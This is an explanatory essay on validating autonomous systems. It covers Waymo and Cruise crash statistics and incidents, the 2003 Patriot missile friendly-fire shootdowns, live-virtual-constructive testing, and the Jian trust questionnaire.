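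The required distance also depends on which human drivers the tester compares a driverless fleet with. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's licensed taxis, which had one crash causing death or serious injury per 134 million miles. The fleet would need to drive about 401 million miles without such a crash to show that it was at least as safe.

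Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, which assumed no deaths. But Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that was the only death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human average. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, with a 21% chance of one or none. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for one.

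The company has tried to fill this gap by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the chain of events, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about familiar dangers such as speeding. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot include a crash that only a driverless car would cause.

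### Building the human benchmark

Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, but the two sets of crash records differ. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Data on human drivers come from police records, and drivers do not report roughly 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries to the police.

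Waymo therefore builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of unreported crashes. It also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If the taxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair human benchmark is 5.

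Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi that crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers if an analyst compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles in crashes for both its taxis and human drivers.

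On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death. The main types of injury crash show where the difference arises:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
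| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes any in which another driver hit the taxi from behind, even if the taxi caused the crash by stopping unexpectedly.

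The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,024. Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. For these totals, the distribution gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. The interval for crashes involving serious injury or death is wider, about 85% to 99%, because the totals are only about 3 and 58.

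These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injuries, for example, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The results for single cities are also less certain than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

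### An independent count and the critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, a rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

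Judgements about which crashes a reasonable person would report could be wrong, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, but together they suggest the cars have a smaller advantage in minor crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early analysis by Waymo's researchers that found a similar pattern. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported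 crashes.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. However, this comparison would miss a doubling of every type of crash, because the mix would stay the same.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports that Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher who made the New York calculation with Wagner, argues that safety dashboards can serve as publicity and understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Other critics it cites point out that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

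Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present level of safety, which includes older cars and distracted drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with its help. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than people driving recent models. This largely answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers, who also drive new cars. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober people. Koopman's objection is harder to answer with crash statistics, because they don't count incidents such as a taxi blocking a fire engine.

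### New software and new cities

Many versions of the software drove those 271.3 million miles, and each update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Waymo combines the versions because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each.

A combined average can hide a recent change for the worse. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for the last 20 million miles. Those miles would include about 27 injury crashes instead of 13, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. An analyst who looked at the last 20 million miles separately would probably notice the increase, but would miss a doubling in serious injuries, because the expected number would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.4.

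Older miles still have some value as evidence, though. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles and is 82% now, even though more than a third of the distance in Waymo's four longest-served areas was driven in the first half of 2026. This is reasonable evidence that the company's process for approving updates has worked so far, but it cannot show that the next update is safe.

Miles driven in one city are also a poor guide to safety in another. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo operates in more than ten cities, but its comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow. It also excludes freeways. The Arizona Daily Star reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars handled construction sites.

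### Passing for the right reason

Companies therefore need tests that they can repeat for each new version, in simulation or on closed tracks. The results are hard to interpret. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ask how a tester can know that a car passed for the right reason. A car may avoid a pedestrian because it detected the person, because its planner's random choices happened to produce a path that missed them, or because it reacted to something unrelated.

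If a random path would miss the pedestrian four times out of five, a car that had not detected anyone would have an 80% chance of passing one test and an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row. Repetition helps only if the tester also varies the right things. Koopman and his co-authors warn that a system can become fitted to a fixed test. Changing the road layout will not reveal this if the weakness is in recognising images. A more direct check is to move the pedestrian and see whether the car's path changes in response.

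*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly against current testing methods. It judges each method by whether it finds failures quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and whether its results support a sound conclusion about the car. Many methods fail to meet one or both criteria.

Some tests are so easy that a reckless car and a careful one will both pass, such as approaching a green light at a speed and distance that let the car through without slowing. Others are impossible, such as when a simulated vehicle cuts in so late that no car could brake in time, and failing them is not evidence of bad driving. Li and colleagues want testers to calculate what the car can physically do, then choose situations that it can handle only by changing its behaviour.

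A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how difficult that judgement can be outside a simulator. In January 2026, a student got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school and hurried into the road between two vehicles. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Perhaps no driver could have stopped in time once she appeared, but a cautious driver might already have slowed down beside a queue of cars near a school. A test that began when the student appeared would leave out the most important decision, which was how fast to drive past the queue.

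Li and colleagues also question two assumptions that let testers generalise from a few results. The first is that a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier version, so a car that stops for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead should also stop for one 30 metres ahead. The second is that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point could also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested violated these assumptions. Testers of such a system cannot skip the easy cases, and a search for the boundary between success and failure may find many scattered boundaries instead of one.

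Li and colleagues conclude that no current method can give strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design cars to behave consistently. Their results come from open autopilots, so they don't show that Waymo's software is equally erratic. Crash rates from real traffic don't depend on either assumption, because they are based on what the car does on the road. But measuring them requires driving very large distances, and a dangerous habit shows up in them only after it has led to crashes.

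### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off. The video, described in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), led NHTSA to open an investigation that October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations. The district's letter, quoted in Government Technology, describes a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

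Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would start moving again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

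The car would therefore have passed a test that ended when it stopped. A few longer tests could also have missed the fault if it was rare. The crash comparisons did not reveal it either, because none of the Austin cars had hit anyone, and the evidence came instead from people outside the company.

The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more in Austin by late January 2026. In one of them, on 12 January, the car stopped and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had been right to stop and send the question. A test would have had to include the remote worker, the images on the worker's screen and the wording of the question to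 find this failure.

Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that in December, Waymo and the school district reviewed the collection of data on the buses' different light patterns. This added a condition that Waymo's engineers could not have covered well without the district's help. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children, and the company refused. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall.

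Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. But nobody can compare the violation rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The problem therefore continued, but the update may still have helped, because the period after it was longer and the fleet was growing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time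 and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic. The software was designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm the situation, and the outage led to so many requests that some cars waited in the road for a response.

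Testing one car at one dead traffic light, however many times, would not reveal this problem, because it arose when many cars needed help at once. Suppose the remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute, but during the power cut 150 arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 50 a minute, so after half an hour 1,500 requests are waiting. A simulation of the whole fleet and its remote workers could reveal such a backlog.

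The event also violated the mileage statistics' assumption that failures are independent, because one cause stopped many cars at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests, and by revising its emergency procedures. The drivers stuck behind the cars were bystanders, and the crash comparison does not include their delays.

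### Firefighters, police and the Cruise crash

Emergency crews had reported similar problems before the power cut. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year in which driverless taxis interfered with its work. In one, firefighters smashed the window of a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to stop it driving towards their hoses. A hose across the road is an unusual obstacle, and the people around it may direct traffic with gestures that aren't in any traffic code.

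Companies now train emergency crews to deal with their cars. This training is useful, but it doesn't show whether the cars respond properly to the crews. Testing that would require real crews who move around and give instructions as they do at a fire. Police, meanwhile, have no driver to question or fine. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires the company to let emergency workers speak to it from the car and order its fleet out of an area.

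The best-known injury to a bystander happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over to the side of the road, which was its standard response, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

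Pulling over after a minor crash is sensible when nobody is under the car. Separate tests of braking and pulling over could both have passed, because the danger arose when the car braked and then pulled over with a person underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. In its recall report, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out such a failure by driving would take 30 million to 300 million miles. An engineer might have found the failure without any driving by asking when it would be dangerous for the car to start moving, as in the hazard analysis that the Pentagon recommends for boats.

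A similar case occurred in Dallas in August 2026. A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Testers should therefore treat a pedestrian just hit by another vehicle as a normal test condition, however rare.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the 2023 crash, and state officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Regulators and outside researchers still depend on companies' own crash reports to calculate how safe driverless taxis are.

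## The Patriot missile system: too much trust, and tests that left people out

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three crew members. They had no control over the system that endangered them, just as pedestrians have no control over driverless taxis. But they belonged to the same coalition as the Patriot crews, so the Army could have included aircrew in its tests.

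The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the radar picture. A computer classifies each object the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

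*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an older American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts after 2003 to make its crews more vigilant.

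Seven years before its report on autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. They had no role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

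Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes what happened to the second one:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the jet's flight path met them.
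2. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically with a code. No reply came.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

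If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. It's less clear whether they had time to ask anyone for help. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time for the decision as less than ten seconds, which is hardly enough for a radio call, though a minute would be. Hawley and the British inquiry may have been timing different parts of the engagement.

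Battalion headquarters and other units knew more about the air traffic than the crew did. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had known more about the aircraft around them. It describes the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it was working on its own, not that a computer was in charge.

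The battery could check for Mode 4, an encrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. However, it thought the Tornado most likely failed to reply because of a power failure in its identification equipment, which might have prevented a Mode 1 reply as well.

The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault. The equipment had passed a check before the engines started, and certain power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without working identification, but only if they knew their identification had failed. The people who planned the return routes had not accounted for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries.

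According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew obeyed their rules for self-defence and the Tornado flew at the published speeds and heights. Both crews could therefore have passed a test that checked each one separately against its own procedures.

### The order that launched a missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

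On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the radar, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile there, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

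Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board give a simpler explanation, in which the system mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. Testers could find that kind of mistake by flying more friendly aircraft past the radar, but this would not reveal a false track that appears only when there is interference. If other radars in the crowded deployment caused the interference, a single battery on a test range could not have reproduced it.

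The standby procedure was supposed to give a human the final decision. It failed because the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do in that mode. Commanders had introduced the procedure because they trusted the system less, so its failure is evidence of confusion about the system's mode more than of excessive trust. A test of the battery crew alone would have missed the problem, because it began with an order from outside the battery.

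*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that military investigators attributed the accident to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not destroying the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair hindsight and doubted that the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft.

UPI (2003) reports that the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, listed avoiding the Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home. The pilots who had to fly past the batteries were indirect users of the system, and a survey of trust among Patriot operators would not have recorded their doubts. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter attacked the battery, bombing a radar.

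### How the crews learned to trust the automatic mode

Before the Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found that its automatic mode coped poorly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told units not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to control each step.

The results were mixed, although the Army regarded them as a triumph. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, point out that 28 American soldiers died in their barracks in Saudi Arabia when a Patriot failed to engage a missile, and that there were repeated reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

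Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that his warning was right, but the British inquiry also found that instructors taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry says the crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, although their training had focused on general threats rather than Iraq's weapons or false alarms. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, calls the crew newly trained. Both descriptions can be true, because the Army's board later said that the training standard was too limited and that the training relied too much on rote drills.

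Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign. If the computer had wrongly classified one flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so only nine of about 50 alarms would have been correct. A crew who had trained mainly against attacks would have had little reason to expect most alarms to be false.

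In Iraq, nine of the eleven engagements by US Patriots were against real missiles. That count leaves out any false alarms that crews dismissed, so it does not show that 82% of the alarms were correct. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Boredom made the supervisors' job harder. The general who asked Hawley's team to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew member who has seen nothing unusual for weeks is poorly prepared to notice that an alarm is wrong, and may have lost the habit of checking.

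### What the earlier tests showed and left out

Several operational tests before 2003 showed that the Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley, the Army assumed operators would make up for this, but it never tested whether they could. Information about the errors did not reach the crews' training or procedures either.

When tests revealed problems with crews' performance, developers often dismissed them as training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed. The Army's rules encouraged this by treating soldiers' performance as a question of support, separate from how well the system worked. Program managers had to produce plans for correcting equipment faults, but testers could not require the commands in charge of training to do the same.

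The air traffic in the tests was also unrealistic. Razin and Alexander report that pre-war testing included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Many flights in Iraq had features that these tests lacked. Even if the traffic had been representative, 300 simulated aircraft without an error would only have put the error rate below 1%, by the rule of three, which would allow up to about 410 errors in 41,000 flights.

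### Why human approval added so little

The Patriot crew's approval was a poor check on the computer's decision, because the crew saw the computer's classification and the missing identification reply, which the computer had already taken into account. The Tornado's crew would have been safer if the person deciding whether to fire had known something that the computer did not. In the example with 41 false alarms, an operator who stopped one in twenty would still allow about 39 launches.

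US rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined this requirement, and that in practice the Army could meet it by having someone sit at the console. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems similarly warns, citing his work, that a human in missile defence may have too little time to respond, or may trust or distrust the system blindly.

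The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator explicitly agrees to it. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this as a step back from full automation. The control would probably have prevented the misunderstanding over the F/A-18, because making a launcher ready would no longer have been enough to fire it. It would have helped the Tornado much less, since the Patriot crew in that case had decided to fire.

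Other changes gave operators a better basis for disagreeing with the computer. Instructors now teach trainees how to question a classification, and cover incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### How much was trust to blame?

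The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. They included the classification criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications, the Tornado's faulty identification equipment and the aircraft's route. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, regardless of how much the crew trusted their computer.

The Defense Science Board named identification first among three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The Board also noted that, with about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure might occur. The other two shortfalls were the lack of a shared picture of the air traffic and the Patriot's largely automatic operation.

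Hawley emphasises trust and training more, partly because his team's task was to study human performance, but the explanations overlap. A crew that treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy was trusting Mode 4 as well as the Patriot's computer, and exercises had shown that Mode 4 was too unreliable to be trusted that way.

Razin and Alexander go further and say that removing any one of the contributing factors would have prevented the deaths. The British inquiry supports this for the Mode 4 reply, but says only that the missing Mode 1 codes and the poor communications made the accident more likely.

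Similar accidents still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from a nearby carrier and narrowly missed another. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that Navy investigators found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had led to a rapid series of missteps. Better calibrated trust in a computer would not by itself fix those problems.

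### The people a wider test would include

The Department of Defense's guidebook lists people who may need to understand an autonomous system: operators, maintainers, engineers, developers, managers, teammates, allies, mission commanders, operational commanders and the testers themselves. Several of these roles correspond to people involved in the 2003 events, which suggest what a test should include:

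| Role | People in 2003 | What to include in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Patriot crew | False missile tracks among real ones |
| Maintainer | Soldiers who prepare the battery's equipment | Missing identification codes |
| Teammate | Neighbouring battery | A slow or overloaded radio relay |
| Ally | Tornado crew | An identification failure with no cockpit warning |
| Mission commander | Tactical director at battalion headquarters | Orders to batteries in different modes |
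| Operational commander | Staff at the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia | Aircraft routes that pass close to batteries |
| Developer | Engineers who set the classification criteria | Threats specific to the region |

According to the guidebook, an interface should give each person enough information to do their job. This standard is too narrow to cover the Tornado crew, who had no Patriot display. They depended on their route, their identification equipment and their instructions, so a test would have to include those too.

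### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Bringing all these people together with thousands of real aircraft would be impractical. Live, virtual and constructive testing instead combines real people using real equipment (live), real people using simulators (virtual) and computer-generated people and equipment (constructive) in one exercise.

A test based on the Tornado incident might put a real crew in a real control station, with a simulator supplying the radar picture. Battalion staff would work at their own consoles, and pilots would fly in cockpit simulators at another base. A computer would simulate several hundred other aircraft and an occasional missile. The testers would then cut the battery's data link and disable one pilot's identification equipment without telling anyone. As that pilot followed the normal route home, the crew's display might show the aircraft as a missile coming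 towards them.

The testers could record whether the crew asked for help, whether the question reached headquarters and whether anyone there recognised the aircraft in time. Nobody would fire a real missile, so the exercise could continue until the crew made a mistake that would have been fatal with real missiles.

The score would also have to count real missiles that the crew failed to stop, or a crew that never fired would get a perfect score. The Army faced this trade-off after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the new rule was never tested against them.

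Testers can vary one part of the exercise to see what difference it makes. Suppose 20 crews face the same false track, ten with the full air picture and ten without it. If two of the first ten fire and seven of the others do, the air picture seems to help. But even if it made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. Testing more crews would reduce this uncertainty, but adding more simulated aircraft would not.

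The Pentagon's test office asked for some of this after the war. Its report for fiscal year 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, recommended simulators that could load a Patriot battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It also recommended tests during joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft. All five flight tests it describes were attempts to hit a target. Such tests show whether a missile works, but not much about whether a crew will hold fire when it should.

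Hawley describes a later Army test that included more of the command structure, adding a coordination centre to the battalion's command post because two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The test still produced friendly-fire engagements, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. Yet these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software, so even a test that reveals human errors may have little effect.

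### What such a test can miss

Cost is the most obvious limit. The guidebook says that live, virtual and constructive testing should save money by replacing some live trials, but that the simulators are expensive and connecting them takes specialist skills. Using real crews also limits the number of tests, because people work in real time. A computer can repeat a simulated flight thousands of times overnight, while a battalion and its headquarters may manage only a few exercises in a day.

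Computer-generated colleagues can behave too well. If every simulated pilot follows the route with working equipment, and every simulated headquarters answers at once, the exercise leaves out the failures that mattered in Kuwait. The ACAS X tests had the same weakness because their simulated pilots always obeyed. Testers can program some colleagues to make mistakes, but only mistakes the testers have thought of, while real people in the supporting roles will also make some that nobody planned.

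The crews' preparation also affects test results. In the Army's later test, crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, and testers restricted or scripted test events to compensate. As a result, testers could learn little about what the system could do. Hawley wants testers to confirm that crews are competent before a test. That would make equipment faults easier to identify, but it could make the system look safer than it would be with ordinary crews. Testing both well-prepared and typical crews would show how much the system depends on training.

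Participants also know that they are in a test. The US had up to 40 batteries in Iraq for 30 days, and there was about one missile to engage for every 130 days that a battery spent on duty. An exercise with three attacks in an afternoon cannot reproduce the boredom of waiting that long. Long watches with rare, unannounced events would come closer. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with surprises.

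Fear is harder to reproduce. Crews in a simulator know the approaching missile cannot kill them, so they may wait longer than they would in war. They may also suspect that the testers have hidden a friendly aircraft among the targets. The share of crews who fire in an exercise is therefore a poor estimate of the share who would fire in combat. It is more reliable to compare, for instance, two displays tested with similar crews under the same conditions, because the artificial setting affects both groups.

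## Experiments that turn trust into a number

The 2012 task force recommended measuring trust that a system "will interact with its supervisor as intended". To do this, testers need to measure whether the system hands over control in time, reports its limits and stops when ordered. They also need to measure what the supervisor believes about the system and how the supervisor uses it.

### What the system does

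Testers can measure the system's side like any other performance. Suppose an uncrewed supply truck must warn its supervisor at least ten seconds before it needs help. The testers put it in 60 situations that it cannot handle and count the late or missing warnings. If they find none, they can use the rule of three to be about 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below 5%. They can also time how long the truck takes to stop after an order, and repeat the test with a weak radio link. To judge how well the truck reports its limits, they need both the share of failures that it warned about and the share of warnings that were unnecessary, because a truck that issued warnings constantly would get a perfect score on the first measure.

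Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the supervisor, so Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, includes people in his definition of a trustworthy system. The system must dependably do its job and avoid undesirable actions, and the people meant to work with it must dependably use it correctly. By this definition, a self-driving car that needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom is not trustworthy, even if every warning comes on time.

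Testers should still record results for the system and its human supervisor separately. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker misinformed it. A single score for the car and the worker together would show a failure, but not which of them had made the mistake.

### The Jian scale

Most researchers measure a supervisor's beliefs with a questionnaire. The most popular one came from a project for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to base it on data about what people mean by trust, because earlier questionnaires had relied on their authors' theories. A journal version by Jian, Bisantz and Drury followed in 2000. The work had three stages:

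1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing, and judged which words on a long list had to do with trust. This produced a set of 96 words.
2. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in general, some trust between people and some trust in automated systems.
3. Thirty more people compared 30 of the words most strongly linked to trust or distrust, rating the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. The researchers used a computer to group similar words, and wrote 12 statements based on the groups.

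People rate each of 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". The tester reverses the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, then averages all 12 answers to get a single trust score.

Nobody operated a machine in any of the three stages, and Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validation. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a guide to questionnaires about people and robots, found in *Trust in Automation* that the scale met only six of their 13 criteria. Jian and colleagues had not defined trust, tested the finished statements or reported how they had turned words into statements.

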